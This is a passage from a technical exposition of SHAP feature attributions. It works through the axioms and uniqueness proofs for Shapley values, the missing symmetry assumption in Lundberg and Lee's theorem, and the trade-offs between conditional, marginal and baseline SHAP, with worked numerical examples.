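|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.414 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.318 | −1 |
| Average | 0.032 | 0 |

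The steeper model gives x a score of larger magnitude against each of the references 1 and 3, but the two scores have opposite signs and, in the steeper model, cancel completely. At x = 3, no reference lies above x, so the scores don't cancel, and the overall score rises from 0.350 to 1.

Sundararajan and Najmi consider the example a failure of SHAP. They accept that the axioms hold for v, but argue that people naturally read them as guarantees about the model f. A user who strengthens the influence of x and sees the score of x drop to zero would be misled by the everyday reading of consistency. The example does not contradict the 2017 definition, which does not refer to slopes.

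The everyday reading of consistency is correct for baseline SHAP with a single reference b. The marginal contribution of feature i is the change in f as feature i moves from b_i to x_i with the other inputs held fixed, which is the integral of the slope along that path. If x_i is above b_i, a steeper model has larger contributions in every coalition, and consistency guarantees a score at least as large. If x_i is below b_i, the contributions and the score become more negative, so the score again grows in magnitude.

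## How the Shapley formula follows from the properties

The Shapley formula gives each marginal contribution a weight that depends on the size of the coalition. No such weights appear in local accuracy, missingness or consistency, yet these properties, together with symmetry, rule out every other formula. Symmetry requires that two features with the same marginal contributions get the same score:

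v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S without i and j ⟹ φ_i = φ_j

Features that meet the condition on the left are interchangeable. Lundberg and Lee left symmetry out of their theorem because they mistakenly believed that consistency implies it, so the derivation needs it as a separate assumption. The derivation first turns the model into a game, then applies a theorem about games that Young proved in the 1980s.

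### From a model to a game

Let f_x(S) be the model's output for x when only the features in S are known, which is what v(S) has meant so far. For the derivation, v now stands for the game that van Batenburg gets by subtracting the base value:

v(S) = f_x(S) − f_x(∅)

The subtraction leaves every marginal contribution unchanged, as *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) notes for games in general.

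Take the model f(x) = 10 + 2x_1 + 6x_1x_2 − 3x_1x_2x_3, the input (1, 1, 1) and a reference input of zeros. Baseline SHAP gives these values:

| Known features | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_x(S) | 10 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| v(S) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The players are the features present in x, because missingness gives the others a score of zero. Local accuracy becomes efficiency, which here means the three scores sum to 5, and consistency becomes strong monotonicity.

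Young's theorem is about rules that can divide any game, so we also need to translate games into models. Given a game v, van Batenburg constructs a model that outputs v(S) at the input where exactly the features in S are present, and 0 at every other input. This works because van Batenburg assumes that different coalitions correspond to different inputs. Every game then comes from some model, so a method that has the properties for all models gives a rule that has the matching properties for all games.

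Young's version of symmetry requires that relabeling the players not change what each of them receives. This is stronger than requiring equal shares for interchangeable players. For example, a rule for two players could split the total equally if they are interchangeable and otherwise give all of it to player 1. This rule meets the weaker requirement but not Young's, because swapping the labels of two players who aren't interchangeable gives the total to the other player. Van Batenburg proves that the two versions are equivalent for strongly monotonic rules, so the weaker one is enough here.

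### Unanimity games

The proof breaks a game down into simple parts. For any non-empty set T of players, the unanimity game u_T is worth 1 to a coalition that contains all of T and 0 to any other. Every game is a sum of multiples of unanimity games,

v = Σ c_T u_T

with exactly one choice of the coefficients c_T, which game theorists call Harsanyi dividends (Feys (2026), in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, uses them to compare rules for dividing a game). Endriss (2025), in *Fairness in Coalitional Games*, computes them from the smallest coalitions upwards. The coefficient of T is v(T) minus the coefficients of all the smaller non-empty sets inside T. In the example, c_1 = 2 and c_2 = c_3 = 0. The pair {1, 2} is worth 8, of which player 1 alone accounts for 2, so c_12 = 6. The other two pairs get 0, and for all three players the coefficient is 5 − 2 − 6 = −3. The game is therefore

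v = 2u_1 + 6u_12 − 3u_123

which has the same coefficients as the model.

The coefficients are unique. Suppose instead that some combination of unanimity games is zero for every coalition, although not all its coefficients are zero. Airiau, in *Cooperative Games Lecture 7*, picks a smallest set T with a non-zero coefficient and evaluates the combination at T. Every other term is zero there, so the combination equals c_T, which is non-zero and therefore contradicts the assumption.

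A coefficient measures the joint effect of a set of features beyond the effects of its subsets. For the sickness score with a symptom-free reference, the coefficient for each single feature is 5, and the coefficient for the pair is 2 − 5 − 5 = −8.

The Shapley value of a unanimity game is easy to find. If the players enter in random order, u_T rises from 0 to 1 when the last member of T enters. Each member is equally likely to be last, so each gets 1/|T|, and everyone outside T gets 0. Marginal contributions add up when games do, so for any game

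φ_i = Σ c_T / |T|

where the sum runs over the sets T that contain i. Each joint effect is split equally among the features that take part in it. For the sickness score this gives 5 − 8/2 = 1 per symptom, as before.

### Young's theorem

By the theorem, the Shapley value is the only efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic way to divide a game. Young's 1982 working paper proves this for superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions are always worth at least as much together as apart. SHAP needs a broader result because its games need not be superadditive. The sickness score is not, because 2 is less than 5 + 5, and neither is the three-feature example, where {1, 2} is worth 8 and the full coalition is worth 5. Pintér (2015) notes in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* that the 1985 version covers all games.

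The Shapley value has the three properties. In any order of entry, the players' contributions add up to the value of the full coalition, so their averages over all orders do too. If i and j are interchangeable, swapping their places in each order turns i's contribution into j's, so their average contributions are equal. Strong monotonicity holds for the same reason as consistency.

We still need to show that no other rule has all three properties. Casajus and Kohl (2012), in *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, give a short proof for all games. Like Young's, it uses only the equality form of monotonicity, which game theorists call marginality: if a player's marginal contributions are the same in two games, the player's share is the same in both. Let φ be any efficient, symmetric rule with this property. The proof is by induction on the number of non-zero terms in the sum of unanimity games.

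If there are no terms, every coalition is worth 0. All the players are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares. By efficiency the shares sum to 0, so each player gets 0.

Suppose we know the shares in every game with at most k terms, and let v have k + 1 terms. If a player i is missing from at least one of the sets T in the sum, we can find i's share by deleting every term whose set does not contain i. Those terms add nothing to i's marginal contributions, because i cannot complete a set it does not belong to by joining a coalition. The marginal contributions are therefore the same in the shorter game, and by marginality, without using symmetry, so is i's share. We already know that share because the shorter game has at most k terms.

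The remaining players, if there are any, belong to every set in the sum. Let i and j be two of them, and let S be a coalition without either. Then S ∪ {i} lacks j and S ∪ {j} lacks i, so neither coalition contains any of the sets in full, and both are worth 0. Players i and j are therefore interchangeable, and by **symmetry** they get equal shares. By efficiency, the remaining players' shares add up to the value of the full coalition minus what everyone else gets, which determines each share. If only one player belongs to every set, efficiency alone determines that player's share.

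So at most one rule has the three properties, and since the Shapley value has them, φ must be the Shapley value. For models, this means that any explanation method with local accuracy, missingness, consistency and symmetry must give the Shapley values of the present features.

### The proof on three features

In the example, v = 2u_1 + 6u_12 − 3u_123, and player 3 belongs only to the set in the last term. Deleting the other two terms leaves the game −3u_123, in which all three players are interchangeable and get −1 each. Player 3 makes the same contributions in this game as in v, −3 to the coalition {1, 2} and 0 to every other coalition, and so also gets −1 in v.

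For player 2, we delete only the first term, which leaves the game 6u_12 − 3u_123. The full coalition is worth 3 in this game, and player 3 gets −1 for the same reason as before. Players 1 and 2 split the remaining 4 equally because they each belong to both sets, so each gets 2. Player 2 therefore also gets 2 in the full game.

Player 1 belongs to every set, so there is nothing to delete. By efficiency, the players' values sum to 5, so player 1 gets 5 − 2 − (−1) = 4.

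| Game | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3u_123 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| 6u_12 − 3u_123 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 2u_1 + 6u_12 − 3u_123 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 5 |

The original formula gives the same numbers. Player 1 contributes 2 to the empty coalition, 8 to {2}, 2 to {3} and 5 to {2, 3}. With weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, the average is 4. Adding the base value to the three scores gives 10 + 4 + 2 − 1 = 15, the model's output.

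The same argument yields the null-feature property, which consistency alone does not guarantee. A null player's marginal contributions are all zero, as they are in the game where every coalition is worth 0. Symmetry and efficiency give everyone 0 in that game, so by marginality a player gets 0 in any game where it is null. This rules out attributing a third of the sickness score to a headache that does not affect it.

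Casajus and Kohl also show that the theorem fails without efficiency or without marginality. Giving every player 0 is symmetric and satisfies marginality but is not efficient. Dividing the total equally is efficient and symmetric but violates marginality, because player 3 would get 5/3 in the full game and 1 in the game without 2u_1, although player 3 contributes the same in both.

### Shapley's own route

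Shapley's 1953 characterisation uses efficiency, symmetry, the null-player axiom and additivity. (Shapley counted three axioms, because his original efficiency axiom also implied that null players get nothing.) Casajus (2012) sets out the full proof, which needs no induction, in *Topics in Cooperative Game Theory*. By additivity, we can divide each term c_T u_T separately and add up the results. Players outside T are null players, so they get 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares. By efficiency these shares add up to c_T, so each member gets c_T/|T|.

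| Term | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2u_1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6u_12 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| −3u_123 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | −1 |

This proof is quicker, but it relies on additivity, the axiom that is hardest to defend. In SHAP, additivity means that a feature's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each model. This helps with tree ensembles, because one can explain each tree separately and add the results. It is less clear why an explanation without this property would be bad. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, call additivity a desirable technical property but find its normative appeal arguably weaker than that of Shapley's other axioms.

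Young's theorem does not use additivity, and its assumptions are weaker. Casajus shows that additivity and the null-player axiom together imply marginality. If player i has the same marginal contributions in v and w, then i is a null player in v − w and gets 0 there, so by additivity i gets the same in v and w. The converse is false. A rule that gives each player the square of what that player is worth alone satisfies marginality, but it is not additive, because doubling the game quadruples the shares.

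Young considered marginality much weaker than the two axioms it replaces, and apparently only slightly stronger than the null-player axiom alone. But together with efficiency and symmetry, it leaves the Shapley value as the only possible rule. The Shapley value is additive, so even someone who doubts additivity must accept it if they accept Young's axioms.

Marginality is still a strong requirement. Suppose we add 1,000x_2 to the example model. The output rises from 15 to 1,015, but feature 1's marginal contributions do not change, so its score must stay at 4. Scores that gave each feature's percentage of the total would break this rule, although a user might well want to know that feature 1 now accounts for very little of the prediction. Basteck and Huettner object to marginality for this kind of reason, particularly when the value of the full coalition changes dramatically.

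A weaker condition requires a player's share to stay the same only if the value of the full coalition also stays the same. Equal division satisfies this condition as well as efficiency and symmetry, so these three properties do not single out the Shapley value. Basteck and Huettner add the null-player axiom and the requirement that a coalition's members not gain in total when that coalition's value falls and all others stay the same. With these additions, the Shapley value is again the only possibility, except in games with exactly two players.

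### Pintér's proof and smaller classes of games

A uniqueness theorem for all games may not hold for a smaller class, because the axioms then cover fewer comparisons, and a rule that violates them somewhere in the full class may satisfy them in the smaller one. The induction above can also leave the smaller class when it deletes terms. For example, the game for "1 OR 1" with zeros as the reference is u_1 + u_2 − u_12, and adding a player never lowers its value. Deleting u_2 leaves u_1 − u_12, which has value 1 for player 1 alone and 0 for both players together, so adding player 2 lowers the value.

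Pintér's proof changes the game in steps instead of using deletion. Each step makes one more player interchangeable with those already matched, while keeping that player's marginal contributions the same. Pintér illustrates this by finding player 2's share in the game v below.

| Game | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
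| w | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

All three players are interchangeable in z, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them 1. Player 3 has the same marginal contributions in w as in z, so by marginality player 3 also gets 1 in w. Players 1 and 2 are interchangeable in w, so they share the remaining 3 equally and get 1.5 each. Player 2 has the same marginal contributions in v as in w, so player 2 also gets 1.5 in v. Similar chains give the other players' shares.

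This works in any class of games that always contains the required intermediate games. Pintér shows that several classes do, including monotone games, where adding players never lowers a coalition's worth, and additive games, where each player contributes the same amount to every coalition.

Both monotone and additive games occur in SHAP. Suppose a credit model must never lower its score when an input rises, and an applicant is above the reference input in every feature. Baseline SHAP then produces only monotone games. By Pintér's result, Shapley values are the only scores with the required properties even if we compare the model only with other models of this kind. Linear models produce additive games under baseline SHAP. To score a feature that contributes c, we compare the model's game with one in which every player contributes c. Symmetry and efficiency give each player a score of c in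 that game, so the feature's score in the original model is also c, which equals β_i(x_i − b_i).

Shapley's axioms are less robust than Young's. Pintér notes that Shapley's axioms characterise the Shapley value on monotone games but not on strictly monotone ones, where adding a player always raises a coalition's value. Strictly monotone games have no null players, so equal division satisfies the null-player axiom trivially. It is also efficient, symmetric and additive, so it satisfies all of Shapley's axioms. Young's axioms still exclude it because marginality also applies to players who contribute.

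Pintér's method also has gaps. With four or more players, it does not cover the superadditive games, because the intermediate game may not be superadditive. In one of Pintér's examples, every pair of players is worth 51 and the full coalition 103, so two separate pairs, worth 102 in total, do not lose by merging. The only game that keeps player 4's contributions and makes all four players interchangeable gives each pair 61 and the full coalition 113, which is less than the 122 that two separate pairs are worth. Young's theorem still holds for superadditive games, because Young's proof keeps the game superadditive by adding terms to it, whereas the proof by Casajus and Kohl deletes terms.

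### Why one model is not enough

The properties cannot determine the scores for a single model on its own. In the three-feature example, no two features are interchangeable, so symmetry does not restrict the scores, and marginality does not apply because it compares two games. That leaves efficiency, which any three numbers that sum to 5 satisfy. The scores 4, 2 and −1 follow only because the method must also satisfy the properties on 6u_12 − 3u_123 and −3u_123. The theorem is therefore about how a method behaves across many models, including models that nobody has trained or would want to use.

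However, we can impose the axioms on far fewer models and still get the Shapley formula. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that for a given game v, it is enough to impose them on the games built by adding and subtracting subgames of v. A subgame counts only the players in a chosen set. In the example, the subgame for player 1 is 2u_1 and the subgame for players 1 and 2 is 2u_1 + 6u_12. Subtracting the first from v gives 6u_12 − 3u_123, and subtracting the second gives −3u_123. The proof used these two games. For baseline SHAP, each corresponds to the model minus a copy in which some features stay at their reference values.

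Van Batenburg's backward translation assigns one model input to each coalition, as baseline SHAP does. Marginal and conditional SHAP average over many inputs, so they need a separate check that every game comes from some model. Every game does if the features are independent and none is constant. For each feature j, there is then a function g_j that equals 1 at x_j and averages 0 over the data. The product of these functions over the features in T is a model that averages 1 when all of T is known and 0 otherwise, so its game is u_T. Weighted sums of such models give every other game.

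With dependent features, some games may be impossible. If two features are always equal, knowing one gives the same information as knowing both, so in conditional SHAP v({1}), v({2}) and v({1, 2}) must be equal. No model can then produce the game u_1, and a uniqueness proof that uses this game no longer works without changes.

Restrictions on the model's output cause a similar problem. Consider a classifier that outputs a probability of 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1) with zeros as the reference, the game is u_1 + u_2 − 2u_12. Deleting u_2 leaves a game with value 1 for player 1 alone and −1 for both players together. These values differ by 2, but two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so no classifier that outputs probabilities has this game. Here the two inputs are interchangeable, so each gets 0 without any deletion, but symmetry does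 not always determine the values in larger games. Explaining the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), avoids the problem because log-odds can take any real value.

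## Why the three properties need symmetry as well

Lundberg and Lee left symmetry out of the 2017 theorem because they considered it "redundant in this setting", but their proof of this redundancy, in the supplementary material, contains an error. Without symmetry, many other attributions satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and some are far from the Shapley values.

### Two counterexamples

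Van Batenburg uses a model with two features, both present in the input. The model's value is 0 when neither feature is known, 1 when only one is known and 3 when both are known. The features are interchangeable, so the Shapley formula gives each 1.5.

Van Batenburg's alternative removes features from the full input one at a time, in their listed order, and assigns each feature the drop in value that its removal causes. Removing feature 1 lowers the value from 3 to 1, so feature 1 gets 2. Removing feature 2 then lowers it to 0, so feature 2 gets 1. This is the fixed-order attribution in which feature 2 enters first and feature 1 second.

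These scores have all three properties. Local accuracy holds because each step starts where the previous one ended, so the scores add up to f(x) minus the base value, which is 3 for this model. Missingness holds because absent features get zero by definition. Consistency holds, as it does for any fixed-order attribution, because each score is a marginal contribution to one fixed coalition.

The two methods differ only in how they divide the joint effect. Each feature is worth 1 alone, and together they are worth 1 more than the sum. The Shapley formula splits this extra unit equally, while the fixed-order attribution gives all of it to the feature that enters last. In the proof of Young's theorem, the symmetry assumption forced an equal split.

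Sundararajan and Najmi had published a counterexample of the same kind years earlier, in Appendix B of their paper. Their model is the product x_1x_2x_3, and each feature is independently 1 with a small probability ε and 0 otherwise. For an input of three ones, if the features enter in the order 1, 2, 3, the average output rises from ε³ to ε², then to ε, then to 1. With ε = 0.01, the three features get about 0.0001, 0.0099 and 0.99, while their Shapley values are equal, at about 0.333 each. As ε approaches zero, the last feature's attribution approaches 1 and the other two approach 0.

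### The faulty step

The supplementary proof tries to derive symmetry from consistency. Van Batenburg locates the mistake just before equation 9, where Lundberg and Lee claim that swapping features i and j gives the required result. This is true only if symmetry already holds. In an online comment, *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, Aaron Fisher traces the error to the same line and identifies the hidden assumption as anonymity, which means that the names of the features must not affect their scores.

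Van Batenburg's game shows what this assumption adds. Swapping the labels of the two features leaves every value in the game unchanged, so consistency requires feature 1 to keep its score of 2, which it does. Anonymity requires feature 1 to take the score that feature 2 had before the swap, which is 1. Only the two requirements together force the features' scores to be equal. Young's version of symmetry is this condition on relabeling, so Lundberg and Lee assumed the axiom they wanted to eliminate.

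Lundberg and Lee conclude from the theorem that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. The error affects this conclusion too, since the fixed-order attribution violates neither. The conclusion does hold for methods that treat interchangeable features alike. LIME is one of these if it fits all coalitions without a penalty, because its weights depend only on how many features are missing. Their objection to LIME therefore still holds.

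### Any weighting of the orders will do

Fisher proves that weighted averages of fixed-order attributions also satisfy the three properties. Give each order r of the features a weight w(r), where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and let

φ_i = Σ w(r) [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

where P is the set of features that come before i in the order r. The attributions add up to f(x) minus the base value in every order, so their weighted averages do too. If none of feature i's marginal contributions falls, its attribution does not fall in any order, and non-negative weights preserve this. The Shapley value is the case where every order has weight 1/M!.

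In van Batenburg's game, let p be the weight of the order in which feature 1 comes first. Feature 1 then gets 2 − p and feature 2 gets 1 + p. The three properties allow any p from 0 to 1, but symmetry requires p = 1/2, so each feature gets 3/2.

Fisher gives a medical example with made-up probabilities. An analyst estimates the chance that a health-care worker has COVID-19, given that the worker has no dry cough, has a fever and has tested positive on a nasal swab.

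| Facts known | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| No cough | 5% |
| Fever | 20% |
| Positive swab | 96% |
| No cough, fever | 15% |
| No cough, positive swab | 93% |
| Fever, positive swab | 99% |
| All three | 98% |

The three facts have to account for a rise of 88 percentage points. The scores below, in percentage points, come from three ways of weighting the orders:

| Orders averaged | No cough | Fever | Positive swab |
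|---|---|---|---|
| All six (Shapley) | −3.3 | 7.2 | 84.2 |
| The two with the swab last | −5 | 10 | 83 |
| The two with the swab first | −2 | 4 | 86 |

The fever's score is two and a half times as large when the swab comes last as when it comes first. Checking this prediction for symmetry cannot rule out either of the lower rows, because no two of the facts are interchangeable. The asymmetry appears only when the same weights are applied to other models, such as the product of three features.

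### Solutions that are not averages over orders

Not all solutions are weighted averages over orders, a question Fisher leaves open. For a given input, a counterexample is to add 1 to feature 1's Shapley value and subtract 1 from feature 2's in every model. The total stays the same, so local accuracy holds, and consistency holds because the shift is identical for all models. The result is absurd because feature 1 gets a score of 1 even in models where it is a null feature.

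Adding the null-feature property removes this solution but still leaves others. With two features, one can give feature 1 the larger of its two marginal contributions and feature 2 the smaller of its two:

φ_1 = max[ v({1}) − v(∅), v({1, 2}) − v({2}) ]

φ_2 = min[ v({2}) − v(∅), v({1, 2}) − v({1}) ]

If the joint effect is positive, feature 1's larger contribution and feature 2's smaller one both come from the order in which feature 2 comes first. If it is negative, both come from the opposite order. Either way, they add up to the right total. The rule is consistent because the larger or smaller of a feature's two contributions cannot fall if neither contribution falls. It also gives null features zero.

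This rule gives 2 and 1 for van Batenburg's game. For the sickness score, which is 5 for either symptom alone and 2 for both, it gives 5 and −3. The first result requires all the weight on the order that starts with feature 2, and the second requires all of it on the order that starts with feature 1, so no fixed weights produce both results.

Game theorists call the averages over orders "random-order values". Clark and Montgomery-Smith (2018), in *Shapley-like values without symmetry*, characterise them by efficiency, additivity and a condition they call reasonableness. In a game where adding players never lowers a coalition's value, reasonableness keeps each player's share between that player's smallest and largest marginal contributions. The max-and-min rule is efficient and reasonable but not additive, so their theorem does not cover it.

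Characterising the random-order values without additivity has proved difficult. *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games* (Khmelnitskaya, 1999) claimed that efficiency, marginality, monotonicity and the null-player property characterise them. Khmelnitskaya withdrew the main result in an *Erratum* (2009) because an example in the original paper was a counterexample to it. *Parallel axiomatizations of weighted and multiweighted Shapley values, random order values* avoids additivity by combining marginality with a new property called coalitional differential dependence.

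### Choosing the order on purpose

Asymmetric Shapley values let the user weight the orders to reflect something known about the features, such as which of them cause others. Fisher says Frye and colleagues argued in 2019 that the weights should follow known causal structure.

Suppose that feature 1 causes feature 2, that the two always have the same value, and that the model uses only feature 2. In conditional SHAP, knowing either feature gives the same information as knowing both. If that information raises the output by 1 from the base value, whichever feature enters first gets the whole 1 and the other gets 0. Weighting the two orders equally gives each feature 1/2, while putting all the weight on the causal order gives 1 to feature 1 and 0 to feature 2.

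Weights can also reflect the order in which people collect information. Fisher's example is a doctor who checks for a broken arm by examining it and then taking an x-ray. The examination may change the doctor's estimate a lot when it comes first, but hardly at all after the x-ray. Doctors almost always examine the arm first, so giving both orders equal weight can understate how much they learn from examinations in practice.

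Fisher also thinks the case for symmetry is weaker for predictions than for games. A company can subtract each employee's recruiting cost from its profit, after which the order of recruitment is arbitrary. But no one can subtract the dollar cost of an x-ray from a probability of fracture, and the order of measurement often reflects that cost.

The drawback is that the user now has to choose the weights as well as the value function. In the example of the two identical features, the choice of weights can put either score anywhere between 0 and 1. A company wanting to make a sensitive feature look harmless could pick an order that gave it no credit. Equal weights prevent this, and Fisher accepts them as a reasonable default for tasks such as debugging a model.

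### Repairing the theorem

Adding symmetry back to the 2017 theorem is not enough, because it can conflict with missingness. Van Batenburg writes that Lundberg and Lee do not specify which features and coalitions their symmetry condition covers. If it also covers absent features, as their consistency condition does, no method can satisfy symmetry, local accuracy and missingness together.

To prove this, van Batenburg takes an input in which feature 1 is present and feature 2 is absent. The value is 0 with neither feature present, 1 with either one and 2 with both. By missingness, feature 2 has a score of 0. The two features are interchangeable, so by symmetry feature 1 also has a score of 0. But f(x) is 1, the value with only feature 1 present, so local accuracy requires the scores to sum to 1. Van Batenburg resolves the conflict by applying symmetry only to pairs of present features and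 coalitions of present features, the same restriction as for consistency.

The printed formula needs correcting too. Equation 8 multiplies each difference f_x(z') − f_x(z' \ i) by the weight

|z'|! (M − |z'| − 1)! / M!

This weight is correct if z' is the coalition before feature i joins, but the z' in the difference already includes i. For a complete row of a table, the weight for the coalition of all M features then contains the factorial of −1, which is undefined. When some features are absent, the formula can be computed, but its scores may violate local accuracy. In van Batenburg's test described earlier, where one of three features is absent, the scores sum to 1 instead of 2.

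In the corrected theorem, let k be the number of features present in x. Exactly one explanation method satisfies local accuracy, missingness, and the restricted forms of symmetry and consistency. It gives absent features zero and each present feature i

φ_i = Σ [ (|S| − 1)! (k − |S|)! / k! ] × [ f_x(S) − f_x(S \ {i}) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S of present features that include i. This is the usual Shapley formula for k players, with S standing for the coalition after i has joined.

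Missingness is still necessary when some features are absent. Without it, a method could give one absent feature a score of 1 for every model and subtract 1/k from the Shapley value of each of the k present features. The scores would still add up to the correct total, and interchangeable present features would still get equal scores. Consistency would hold because the changes are the same for every model.

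### Corrections and later papers

Lundberg and Lee have corrected the formula but apparently not the claim that symmetry is redundant. Fisher, who discussed the problem with them, mentions an errata document listing a small typo in equation 8, but no correction to the theorem's conditions. In October 2025, Van Batenburg still treated the claim as an uncorrected error.

Other papers still state the theorem with three properties. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, also from October 2025, cites Lundberg and Lee for the statement that the Shapley value is the attribution that satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Just before this, it lists symmetry among the four properties that uniquely determine the Shapley value in game theory. Leaving symmetry out of the theorem does not affect the paper's numerical results, because they are estimates of ordinary Shapley values, which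 satisfy symmetry.

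## Properties of the value function and properties of the model

The corrected theorem yields one set of scores for each value function v, but it does not determine whether to use conditional, marginal or baseline SHAP. The uniqueness result still holds for any chosen v, so Sundararajan and Najmi go too far when they argue that this open choice makes the result meaningless. However, as with consistency, a property that holds for v may fail when restated for the model f.

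### Half the credit for an unused feature

Sundararajan and Najmi show this with a small data table. The input to explain is the rare first row, where x and y are both 5.

| Probability | x | y | Model y² | Model x | Model y² + x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The model y² does not depend on x. When ε is close to zero, its average output is about 2.5, so the two scores must sum to 22.5. In conditional SHAP, knowing either that x is 5 or that y is 5 identifies the first row, so the value function rises to 25 as soon as one feature is known. Whichever feature is added first gets 22.5 and the other gets 0. On average each gets 11.25, so x receives half the credit even though it has no effect on the model's output.

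Adding x first raises v by 22.5, so x is not a null feature of v and the null-feature property still holds. Marginal SHAP instead draws y from its overall distribution when only x is known, so v stays at 2.5 and x gets an attribution of 0.

The same table appears to show that conditional SHAP is not linear in the model. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the model y² with y as its only feature, which gives y a score of 22.5, and the model x with x as its only feature, which adds nothing to y's score. For the sum of the two models, the base value is 3.5 and knowing either feature is enough to determine the output of 30, so each feature scores 13.25. Linearity would require y to score 22.5.

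This failure depends on changing the list of features from one model to the next. If x and y are players in all three games, y gets 11.25 for the first model and 2 for the second (half of 5 − 1), which add up to 13.25. The conditional average of a sum of models is always the sum of their conditional averages, so conditional SHAP is linear as long as the features stay the same. The problem affects anyone who explains each tree of an ensemble using only the features that the tree uses. On a diabetes dataset, Sundararajan and Najmi saw large failures of linearity with just two trees of depth two.

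*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows the same dependence on the list of features by duplicating a column. Suppose A and B are independent, each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model outputs their product. For an input with both equal to 1, knowing either feature alone leaves the average output at 0, while knowing both raises it to 1, so each gets 1/2. If we add a feature C that always equals B, A's conditional SHAP score rises to 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each. The predictions are the same, but B and C together now get less than B had alone. If B were a sensitive attribute and C a perfect proxy for it, two fairness audits of the same model could report different scores for B merely because one included C.

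A feature's conditional SHAP score can fall when the feature's value rises, even if the model's output rises with it. Suppose the model is f(x, y) = 100x + y and the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. Raising y from 0 to 1 while x = 1 raises the output from 100 to 101 but lowers y's score from about 16.1 to about −7.9. This happens because y is 0 only when x is 1 in these data, so a low y is a sign of a high output.

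For the other expectation, let the model be x + y, with x and y independent and each equal to 1 or 2. If x is 2 half the time and y is 2 in 90% of cases, then at the input (2, 2) the score is 0.5 for x and 0.1 for y. The scores differ because y is 2 much more often than x is, even though the model treats the two features identically and they have the same value. Marginal SHAP gives the same scores because the features are independent.

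| Expectation about the model | Conditional SHAP | Marginal SHAP | Baseline SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused features get zero | Can fail | Holds | Holds |
| Scores for a sum of models add up | Holds if the list of features is fixed | Holds | Holds |
| If f never falls as a feature rises, neither does the feature's score | Can fail | Holds | Holds |
| Features with equal roles in f and equal values get equal scores | Holds if the distribution treats them alike | Holds if the distribution treats them alike | Holds if their reference values are equal |

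### True to the model or true to the data

Conditional SHAP does worst in this table, but this is a weakness only if the aim is to describe f. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) takes this as the aim and treats attribution as a causal problem. The inputs of a program cause its output, and changing an input that the program never reads has no effect. Marginal SHAP treats the known inputs as set by intervention. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) goes further and rejects conditional SHAP for correlated features, arguing that it presents correlations as causal effects.

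Marginal and baseline SHAP evaluate the model on unrealistic inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset with two independent features and a third that is their product. To explain the row (2, 3, 6), marginal SHAP sometimes keeps the 2 and the 3 but draws the third value from other rows, which produces inputs like (2, 3, −1). No training example looked like this, so the model's output there may be arbitrary, yet it affects the scores. Frye and colleagues therefore argue for conditional SHAP in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland also favored conditional SHAP for applications in risk management, because unrealistic inputs can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores.

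In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues reply that the choice depends on the application. They use the linear model x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and explain the input (1, 1, 1). Marginal SHAP gives scores of 1, 2 and 3. Suppose the features are normally distributed and only x_2 and x_3 are correlated, with correlation ρ. Learning that x_2 is 1 raises the expected value of x_3 from 0 to ρ, so x_2 contributes 2 + 3ρ if it comes before x_3 and 2 − 2ρ if it comes after. Its conditional score is the average, 2 + ρ/2, and the score of x_3 is 3 − ρ/2. As the correlation approaches 1, both scores approach 2.5, because the two features become indistinguishable in the data even though they have different coefficients in the model.

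One test used a logistic regression trained to predict loan default. For each applicant, the features were ranked by their marginal or conditional scores, and up to ten were replaced, one after another, with the population mean. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. The test's design nearly guarantees this result, since for a linear model the marginal score β_i(x_i − μ_i), where μ_i is the mean of feature i, is exactly the amount that the replacement removes from the model's output. The test does show that conditional scores are a poor guide to which inputs to change, but not whether a real applicant could change one input without affecting the others.

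The second test favours conditional SHAP. It used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to dropped genes that were correlated with those the lasso had kept. This suits a biologist looking for genes to study, who cares more about the disease than about one fitted model. Another remedy is to fit an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features, so that marginal SHAP also spreads the credit.

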